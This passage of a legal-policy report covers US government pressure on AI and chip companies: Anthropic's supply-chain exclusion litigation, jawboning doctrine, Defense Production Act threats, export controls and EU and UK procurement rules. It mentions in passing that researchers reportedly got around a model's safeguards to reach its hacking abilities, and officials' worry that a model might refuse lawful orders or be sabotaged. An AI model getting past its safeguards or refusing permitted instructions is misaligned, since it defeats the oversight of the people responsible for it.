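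| 19 May | D.C. Circuit | The panel hears oral argument |
| 24 June | D.C. Circuit | The panel joins Anthropic's challenge to the June decision to the original case |
| 27 August | California | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The panel upholds the exclusion |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | D.C. Circuit | The government opposes it |

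The March injunction restored the position as it stood on 27 February, before the posts. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

In August, Lin had to choose a permanent remedy. The government wanted her to leave the designation in force while the department corrected it. The D.C. Circuit had done this for Hesai, where it found only procedural errors, so a company can prove that officials denied it a hearing and still remain designated while they redo the process. Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation because Hegseth had also misapplied Section 3252, and because the government had shown no harm from the five months her injunction had been in force.

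Lin also granted a permanent injunction, because cancelling Hegseth's measures would not have stopped civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's order again. The injunction leaves agencies free to end their dealings with Anthropic by lawful means. Lin refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. In October, National Law Review reported no further action in the California case after the injunction.

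None of this suspended the Section 4713 exclusion. The department began removing Claude under its 180-day order of 5 March, whose deadline passed on 1 September, and replaced Anthropic on its classified networks. By 1 May, the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on those networks, according to Harris and Cho's brief for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Since the September ruling, the department can still enforce the exclusion in its own systems and in contractors' defence work, but not Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies may use Claude again but do not have to.

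In its rehearing petition, Anthropic claims that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth did not give the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with earlier due process decisions. According to Foretek, the government replied that the case raises no broadly significant legal question for the full court.

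The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive. A rehearing would not by itself return Claude to military systems, because Hegseth's own order excludes it and stays in force until he withdraws the order or a court blocks it.

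## Threats, requests and deals outside the contract

Anthropic could challenge the measures of February and March 2026 in court because officials had put them in writing and agencies had acted on them. Officials often pressure a company in a phone call or meeting instead, and the company may comply before any agency acts. Americans use the term "jawboning" for informal requests or threats that officials make to a private party without issuing a binding order.

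An official who persuades gives reasons and leaves the company free to refuse without official penalty. An official who threatens says the company will be penalized if it refuses. Compulsion is a legal order to act, so a court can ask which statute authorizes it. In a bargain, each side gives something up, and the company may gain more than it gives up.

A threat can look like a bargain. Suppose a city offers a builder a permit if she pays for a playground. If she needs an exception from the zoning rules, the city is offering her something she has no right to. But if her plans already meet every rule, it is threatening to withhold a permit she is entitled to. The Supreme Court requires such demands on landowners to be connected to the building's effects and roughly proportionate to them. In Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District (2013), it applied that rule to demands for money.

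### Where persuasion becomes coercion

In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young people. The commission could not fine or prosecute anyone, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. Police officers later visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor withdrew the books. The Supreme Court found the commission's conduct unconstitutional, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threats.

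The U.S. Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) involved Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that supervises insurers and banks. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, she urged the companies she regulated to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The NRA alleged that she also privately offered to overlook other breaches of insurance law by Lloyd's, an insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups.

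The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an official may criticise a view forcefully and try to persuade others, but may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression" (quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling*, 2024). A plaintiff must show that a reasonable listener who knew the context could take the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

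Several appeals courts weigh four factors, according to the Congressional Research Service:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority
- whether the listener took the words as a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

No single factor in the four-part test is decisive. The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* explains that the lower court erred in *Vullo* by judging each of the NRA's allegations separately, when together they described a campaign. SCOTUSblog notes that Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, worried that the factors could distract judges from the basic question of whether there was a threat.

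Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic would be an easy case under these factors, since he named a deadline and a penalty. A friendly call from a president who also controls a company's export licences is much harder to classify. Bantam Books and Vullo also protect only speech, so a company that officials press to sell shares or delay a product may have to rely on some other law.

### Why Murthy v. Missouri left complaints without a remedy

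Four weeks after Vullo, the Supreme Court decided Murthy v. Missouri (2024). According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users had accused federal officials of coercing platforms into removing posts about COVID-19, elections and other subjects. The Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown an injury that the officials caused and a court order could fix. It therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

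Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed out that the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before much of the government's pressure. Each user had to connect a particular removal to particular officials. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that this was likely to happen to them again, but the officials' contacts with the platforms had declined. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that a coercive campaign "carried out with enough sophistication" might now escape review.

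The platforms had much better evidence of what officials had told them, but they did not sue. Two months after the ruling, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Congress that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressured his company over COVID-19 posts in 2021. He said he regretted not speaking out more. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill has reason to stay quiet, and the people whose posts it suppresses may never learn enough about what officials said to bring a case.

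Even a plaintiff with good evidence may recover no damages. When Vullo's case returned to the Second Circuit, the court held in 2025 that she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. Anthropic was in a stronger position than most targets of informal pressure because it was both the company under pressure and the plaintiff, and its head of policy had heard Hegseth make his threats.

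### What the Defense Production Act allows

One of those threats was to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government regularly uses it to have its orders filled first. Applied to AI, that power would give the Defense Department earlier access to the same Claude that other customers get.

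The Defense Production Act allows the president to require a company to accept a contract it can perform, and to allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Presidents used the allocation power to ration metals such as copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but courts have rarely examined it. President Biden used a different part of the Act to require AI developers to report on their training and safety tests. His order, since rescinded, did not require anyone to sell anything.

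Hegseth's threat could have meant that the department would make Anthropic remove restrictions from its contract or adapt the model itself, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. Dodge, an expert quoted in the article, said either would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA".

On the contract terms, the government could argue that Claude without a usage policy is the same product sold on different conditions. This argument is helped by the fact that Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. The Act's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its usual terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.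 Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government, though neither side has an easy case.

The government would find forced retraining harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. It could cite the Defense Production Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge, has argued that Congress would have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make. Courts have also been sceptical when agencies find vast powers in ambiguous statutes. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, a magistrate judge in New York refused, although the law in that case gave the government weaker support than the Defense Production Act would. Anthropic might also argue that retraining would force it to express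 values it rejects, a First Amendment question that no court has settled.

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the threat as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. A company forced to build military software would have more reason to sabotage it.

The department never had to defend the threat, because it chose the supply chain designation instead. Refusing an order under the Act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court for emergency relief. The legal uncertainty therefore helped Hegseth. As Rozenshtein observes, he needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of trying to "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She and Senator Andy Kim,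 both Democrats, warned that misuse would destroy bipartisan support for the Act.

### A share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China

The Trump administration has also received money or shares through deals with technology companies. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that the ban halved Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump in July and argued that the United States was giving up a huge market to Chinese rivals. Within days, Nvidia said the administration was reversing the ban, according to The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*.

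In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China in return for export licences. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had negotiated him down. The White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality of the arrangement. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it.

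The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The government probably could not avoid these rules by calling its percentage of chip revenue a service charge. In United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp. (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on the exporter's use of the harbour. The chip payment also depends on the value of the goods and not on the exporter's use of a government service.

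The government's best defence is that nobody has a right to export a controlled chip, so Nvidia was like the builder who needs an exception. The companies also agreed to pay and expected to profit. But the payment had no connection to the reason for controlling the chips. If the H20 would strengthen China's military, paying the government 15 percent of the price does not make it safer. If officials had concluded that selling it was harmless or even useful, they had no security reason to deny a licence to a company that would not pay.

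The companies best placed to sue had little reason to, since they might have lost their licences if they had won. The terms changed before any court ruled on them. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, using Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows import restrictions for national security. Chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, so the United States would collect the money through the tariff when they arrived.

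The tariff rests on a published order and a specific statute, both of which the August deal lacked. An exporter could still argue that a tax on chips imported only to be re-exported is effectively an export tax.

### The government's stake in Intel

On 7 August 2025, Trump posted that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". A Republican senator had just questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies, and Cadence, a software firm Tan used to run, had recently agreed to plead guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Tan met Trump four days later, and Trump then praised him.

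On 22 August, Intel agreed to sell the government a stake of about 10 percent. The government bought 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, below the market price, for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors, with limited exceptions. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority control of its chip manufacturing business.

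The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees but does not mention buying shares. However, it lets the commerce secretary enter into "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate, which gives the government a reasonable argument that it could buy them. Taxpayers also have an interest in sharing the gains when they finance a private company, and by January 2026 the shares were worth more than twice what the government had paid.

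But under the original award, Intel could already have received most of this money by reaching construction and production milestones, without giving up any shares. The new agreement dropped most of those conditions, so Intel got its money sooner and the government gave up some of its leverage to get the factories built. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely Intel was to reach the milestones, which was uncertain because it had delayed its main Ohio project.

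Trump's account makes the deal look more like the product of a threat. He said Tan had arrived "wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion. No law gives a president power to dismiss the head of a private company. Tan's business in China raised legitimate questions, but a government stake in Intel did nothing to answer them. If Trump dropped the demand for Tan's resignation because Intel handed over shares, he used a security concern to obtain something unrelated. The public record does not establish that, since he may have dropped the demand because Tan answered his questions.

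### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

In November 2026 Trump reportedly intervened to restore Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. The board had accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November, after he admitted an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. On 17 November the chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring him back. Five days later they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. The article also cites a report by Semafor, a news site, that Trump had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang.

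Trump took credit for Huang's reinstatement, telling CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do," in an interview reported in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Vice President JD Vance had also helped make the case to the directors. In the statement, Jones said only that Huang was the right leader and that his return served shareholders, employees, partners and customers. Outlook India's *'I Convinced Nvidia Board'* notes that Nvidia acknowledged input from senior government officials but did not name Trump.

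These accounts are compatible, because the directors could have listened to the president and also thought Huang was good for the company. Its shares had fallen after he left and rose more than 31 percent on the day it announced his return. As with the platforms in Murthy, the board's own incentives make it hard to isolate the effect of official pressure.

There is no public evidence that Trump threatened Nvidia, so on what is known this was persuasion. But the administration controls the company's export licences, and the directors would have known this without being told. The administration also assured them that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Only ten days before the vote, the attorney general had said that the FBI was still investigating the woman and that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy. If security officials had independently cleared Huang,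 the assurance was useful information that only the government could provide. If they gave it because the president wanted his friend back, they used public authority for a private purpose. Neither Nvidia nor the White House has published enough to show which happened.

### Voluntary safety commitments

Many people who object to Hegseth's demands would welcome official pressure on AI companies to be more careful. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to test models before release and protect them from theft. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports that they also promised to share information about risks and tell the public about their models' limits.

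The White House relied almost entirely on persuasion. It published the same terms for competing companies and set no penalty for refusing. The companies may have signed partly to discourage stricter laws, but a president is allowed to ask Congress for them. But enforcement was weak, since a company that broke a promise faced only bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had deceived consumers.

The Trump administration made a similar arrangement on 29 September 2026. The heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and oversight by independent directors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not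 sign, which suggests that companies could decline.

### Limits on new models in June 2026

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation on testing powerful models before release. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from others at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone.

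The concern was justified, because researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities. The Commerce Department's legal authority for the order was much less certain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

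Lutnick exempted trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions on 26 June, and the Commerce Department ended the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

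While Anthropic's order was in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first such request to an American AI company before a release. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model".

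Nobody reported a threat, and a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order to Anthropic. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, so it had reason to worry about what might follow if it refused even a polite request. The request was probably a reasonable precaution, but it would have been easier to accept as voluntary if the White House had published its criteria and said that OpenAI could decline without penalty.

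### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, who said the agency had made the request some weeks earlier (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

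Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings (Anthropic, 2026). They did not mention a request to pause. They warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that testing continued.

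The government had a strong reason to ask for a pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. A pause can be reversed once the danger has passed, unlike the publication of a method of attack. Secrecy also had a purpose, because announcing the request would have shown foreign governments where to look. The strongest reason against a long pause is that defenders need to know which systems to replace.

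An agency may ask a company for help without a statute, but even a good reason does not give it legal authority to punish the company for refusing. Research and publication also have some constitutional protection. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that export rules requiring a licence to publish encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. If the NSA hinted at penalties to stop researchers from publishing, Vullo would apply just as it would to officials who demanded fewer safeguards.

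No report describes such a hint, but VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" but calls the cooperation on encryption "smart, proactive thinking". Officials have also begun to cite the September accord. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, telling AI companies to act responsibly "as they committed" in that document.

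The NSA has tried a more open method before. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. The panel published its reasoning, one member dissented publicly, and researchers could ignore the agency's advice. A request about undisclosed weaknesses cannot be as public while the danger lasts, but the NSA could put it in writing with an end date and give a copy to the congressional intelligence committees.

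## Limits on political influence over contracts in other countries

A company can refuse an official's request more easily if it knows the official cannot take away its other government work in retaliation. Procurement law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives suppliers some protection by listing the reasons a public buyer may exclude them. Both make exceptions for national security, which leave ministers considerable discretion.

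### Grounds for exclusion in the European Union

Article 57 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) divides the grounds for excluding a bidder into those a buyer must apply and those it may apply. Buyers must exclude a company if a court has convicted it, in a final judgment, of certain crimes, such as corruption, fraud or terrorist offences. They must also exclude a company if a court or authority has confirmed in a final decision that it has unpaid taxes.

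The optional grounds include bankruptcy, grave professional misconduct, bid-rigging and attempts to influence the buyer improperly. Significant or persistent failures on earlier public contracts also count, but only if they led to termination, damages or a similar sanction. The article does not mention refusing a proposed contract term. A bidder that will not meet a buyer's requirements can lose that contract, but it can still compete for others.

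A company with misconduct on its record can still bid if it proves that it has corrected the problem, a process European lawyers call "self-cleaning". It must pay or promise compensation, cooperate with investigators and take concrete steps to prevent a repeat, such as replacing managers. A buyer that finds these steps insufficient must explain why. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 14 January 2021* (2021), in a Belgian case, held that companies can rely on this right directly in national courts. Without self-cleaning, an exclusion can last up to five years from a conviction or three years from other misconduct, unless a court's final judgment sets a different period.

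Self-cleaning works well for a builder that bribed an official, but it would do little for an AI supplier in Anthropic's position. The supplier could "cure" its refusal only by giving up its usage policy, which is what the government wanted.

### The security exception and the Lithuanian cases

The directive does not apply to a contract if a government cannot protect its essential security interests by less intrusive means. Most military purchases fall under a separate law, Directive 2009/81/EC, which lets a buyer reject a company that lacks the reliability needed to exclude risks to the state's security. The evidence can come from secret sources. A European defence ministry in a dispute like the Pentagon's would probably rely on this provision. Even an honest supplier might count as unreliable if its product could refuse an order, which would give the ministry an argument much like Judge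 Katsas's.

Two Lithuanian cases now before the Court of Justice concern how far a government can exclude companies from ordinary purchasing on security grounds. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Lithuania allowed buyers to exclude companies that endangered national security. One buyer excluded Autovici from a competition to supply cars because security officials had reported its links to foreign entities they considered a threat. Another excluded Skinest Baltija, a supplier of railway equipment, partly because of government decrees from 2018.

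Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 8 September. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *L’exclusion des marchés publics pour des raisons de sécurité nationale est compatible* (2026), he accepted that each country decides its own security needs, and that a security body may issue opinions that bind public buyers. But that body must assess each company individually, act proportionately and give reasons that the company can challenge in court.

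Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions* (2026) adds that the threat must be real, present and sufficiently serious. Officials must use up-to-date information, consider whether the threat matters to the particular contract, and set an exclusion period and review it. In Biondi's view, however, security exclusions fall outside Article 57, so companies cannot rely on self-cleaning or the usual time limits. His opinion does not bind the court. Jones Day's *EU court to clarify EU boundaries on national security measures* (2026) describes a similar earlier opinion, from March, in which another advocate general said that Estonia's restrictions on foreign 5G equipment must pass a strict proportionality test.

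Maculevičienė (2026) warns in *The Balance Between National Security and EU Public Procurement Law* that separating the security body from the buyer can create an "accountability gap" if neither answers the company's objections. The Pentagon had the opposite problem, because Michael was both negotiator and assessor and nobody independent checked his reasoning.

### The 2026 proposal for new EU rules

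The European Commission proposed a single procurement law for the whole EU on 9 September 2026, the day after Biondi's opinion. One provision would let a buyer assume that a company lacks the necessary professional abilities if the buyer learns "by appropriate means" that the company presents a security concern, according to Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regime* (2026). This standard looks much easier to meet than Biondi's test. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* also describes new rules for removing a company on security grounds after work has begun.

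The European Commission's proposed overhaul of EU procurement rules would leave defence contracts under the 2009 directive (Crowell & Moring, *European Commission Proposes Overhaul Of EU Public Procurement Rules*, 2026). EU institutions hope to agree on a text by the end of 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Public Procurement Act*, 2026). The rules would apply two years after they enter into force.

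A separate cybersecurity proposal would let the Commission label some technology suppliers "high-risk" and exclude them from public procurement. Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that the label would apply to suppliers controlled by foreign countries that the Commission has identified as a cybersecurity concern. In this respect the proposal is narrower than Section 4713, because a European company would not be labeled high-risk just for disagreeing with its own government over contract terms.

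### The British debarment list

The Procurement Act 2023 created a public list of suppliers that British public buyers must or may exclude. A minister decides whether to investigate a supplier and whether to add it to the list, according to the UK Government's *Debarment Review Service Scope and Remit*. Civil servants carry out the investigations, and a specialist National Security Unit for Procurement handles security cases.

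Moody (2025), in *Procurement Act 2023 the new Debarment Regime*, sets out the steps for debarring a supplier. Before investigating, the minister must have reason to suspect that a ground for exclusion applies. After the investigation, the minister writes a report and gives it to the supplier, leaving out sensitive security or commercial material where necessary. A minister who decides to add the supplier to the debarment list must notify it and then wait eight working days, during which the supplier can ask a court to suspend the decision. Crowell & Moring's *Changes to the UK Procurement Regime in 2025* adds that the supplier can offer evidence of self-cleaning during the investigation, and that the notice must explain the decision and how to appeal.

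A supplier's appeal succeeds only if the minister made a material mistake of law. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance* (2025) explains that the court can then order the minister to pay the costs of bids the supplier lost because of the mistake. The supplier cannot recover damages for the contracts it might have won, according to *UK Government Suppliers Need to Mind Their Ps and Qs*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block. The commentary also criticises the government's "very wide discretion" over what counts as a security threat. In security cases, the supplier may have to leave the courtroom while the judge hears secret evidence.

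The Act has two national security grounds for excluding suppliers. Under the mandatory ground, every buyer must exclude a listed supplier, but only from the kinds of contract described in its entry. The UK Government's *Debarment List* has a column for this description. Under the discretionary ground, a buyer may exclude a supplier that it considers a threat. Courts have had little opportunity to interpret either ground. The UK Government's web page *The National Security Unit for Procurement*, still online in mid-2026, says the list will stay blank until a minister adds the first name.

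### A British minister and an AI supplier that refuses

Suppose the Ministry of Defence uses a model from a London company, and the company's usage policy forbids the model from choosing targets without a person's approval. The ministry asks the company to drop the restriction, and the company refuses. The prime minister then wants the company out of all government work.

The ministry could replace the model without accusing anyone of being a threat. It could let the contract expire, or end it early if the terms allow, and make targeting a requirement in the next competition. The company would lose that work because it did not offer what the ministry wanted.

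Keeping the company out of other contracts would be much harder. Refusing a new term does not breach the old contract and is hard to call professional misconduct, so the government would probably have to use a national security ground. Before the company could be put on the list, the responsible minister would have to start an investigation and the security unit would examine the company's software, so an announcement by the prime minister would not be enough. At that stage the company could show, for example, that it has no way to switch off a model the ministry has already installed. Anthropic did not get to make this point to the government until after it had sued.

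The minister would then have to decide whether the refusal makes the company a threat. The best argument for listing it is that a model trained to refuse some requests might also refuse a legitimate order in battle. That could justify keeping the model out of weapons systems, and the minister could limit the entry to those systems, but it would not justify a ban on using the same model to book hospital appointments.

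An official record of the prime minister's anger would help the company in court. In R v Lewisham London Borough Council, ex parte Shell UK (1988), a London council had boycotted Shell's products over the company's links with apartheid South Africa. The court accepted that the council could consider race relations in its own area, but held the boycott unlawful because the council also wanted to force Shell to cut those links. A minister who listed an AI company to make it rewrite its usage policy would risk the same result. The minister would argue that the policy itself creates the danger, which is more plausible for a military supplier than it was for a petrol company.

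The government could avoid many of these rules for a particular purchase. The Act lets buyers exempt some contracts for security reasons, and the UK Government's *Guidance Exclusions Annex 2 National Security Grounds* excludes "exempted contracts" from its scope. An exemption would give the ministry more freedom to choose another supplier for a secret system, but it would not put the London company on the debarment list. The prime minister could also dismiss a minister who refused to list the company, but the successor would still have to complete the same steps and defend the decision in court.

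### How China stopped Ant Group's share sale

Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, planned to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong in November 2020. Malay Mail (2020) valued the sale at $37 billion, which would have made it the largest in history. On 24 October, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators and banks at a conference in Shanghai.

Officials summoned Ma and other executives to a closed meeting on 2 November. Global Voices' *Beijing's misgivings with tech billionaire Jack Ma* (2020) quotes Ant as saying afterwards that they had discussed "the health and stability of the financial sector". The same day, regulators published draft rules requiring online lenders to provide at least 30 percent of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended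 the listing, citing the meeting and changes in the regulatory environment. Ant then halted the Hong Kong listing too.

Those events are well documented, but the evidence that Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, made the decision himself comes from unnamed officials. On 12 November The Wall Street Journal reported that he had ordered regulators to investigate Ant and stop the sale. The government did not immediately comment. Na notes in *Even the Supreme Leader Feels Displeased with Ma Yun* that the report did not establish whether the idea had started with Xi. According to Euromoney's *Spinning Ant’s IPO*, the Journal reported in February 2021 that the political identities of some of the people who stood to profit were a further reason for the decision.

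*Jack Ma's stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face* (Chandler and McGregor, 2020) observed that many analysts saw the decision to suspend Ant's IPO as a reminder to Ma of who was in charge. The regulators also had a serious policy reason. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks would have suffered most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. The two explanations are compatible, but the lending risk does not explain why officials waited until the last moment, after approving the sale and hearing Ma's speech.

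The campaign that followed reached beyond Ma. In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba, the online retailer he co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. Regulators also made Ant reorganise as a financial holding company under central bank supervision. The food delivery company Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi received large fines in 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan.

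Meituan and Didi were also fined, although they had no part in Ma's speech, which suggests a wider policy. This does not rule out a personal motive for stopping Ant's share sale. Chinese law allows companies to sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the same party leadership that reportedly decided to stop the sale. Ant never publicly contested the decision, so no judge compared the official reason with the reported one, as Judge Lin did for Hegseth's decision.

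### Favouritism in Hungary and Britain

Individual disputes cannot show how often politicians steer contracts. *Grand corruption and government change* (Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas, 2019) examines large sets of procurement records from Hungary and the United Kingdom. Both countries replaced a centre-left government in 2010, so the researchers could study how the change affected which companies won contracts.

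"Grand Corruption and Government Change" (Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas, 2020) found that politically favoured companies won 50 to 60 percent of the central government contracting market in Hungary, compared with 10 percent in the UK. It attributes the difference to how much influence politicians have over the institutions that award contracts and hold officials to account. The Hungarian government elected in 2010 had a two-thirds majority in parliament, which allowed it to rewrite the constitution and reshape many of those institutions.

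The method identifies favouritism from patterns in the market, so it cannot prove that an official rigged any particular contract. A new government may also buy different things from different companies for honest reasons. Because the study compares only two countries, it cannot easily separate the effect of their institutions from other differences between them. But a gap this large is hard to explain by changing needs alone.

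The comparison also casts doubt on how much written rules can achieve by themselves. Hungary and the UK were both EU members in 2010, and the same EU procurement directives covered their larger contracts. A list of exclusion grounds protects suppliers only if the officials, auditors and judges who apply it can resist pressure from the government.

### What American suppliers lack

The rules for ordinary American debarment protect a company in much the same way as the European rules. The protections differ most when a department uses a supply chain designation instead.

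A British minister must notify a supplier before adding it to the debarment list, even on security grounds, whereas Section 4713 let Hegseth declare the matter urgent and notify Anthropic afterwards. A British entry made on security grounds must also describe the contracts it covers. Hegseth's order covered all of his department's systems. The American requirement to consider less intrusive measures resembles a European proportionality test. However, Biondi would require an individual assessment, including whether the threat matters to each contract, and the D.C. Circuit did not demand one.

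In other respects, American suppliers are better off than British ones. Anthropic could bring a free speech claim, and Judge Lin examined the officials' motives closely. A British supplier can challenge a listing only for a mistake of law, and its lawyers might not see all the evidence. The main weakness of the American system is therefore how it treats suppliers before a decision, when they still have a reasonable chance of changing it.

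### Proposals in Congress

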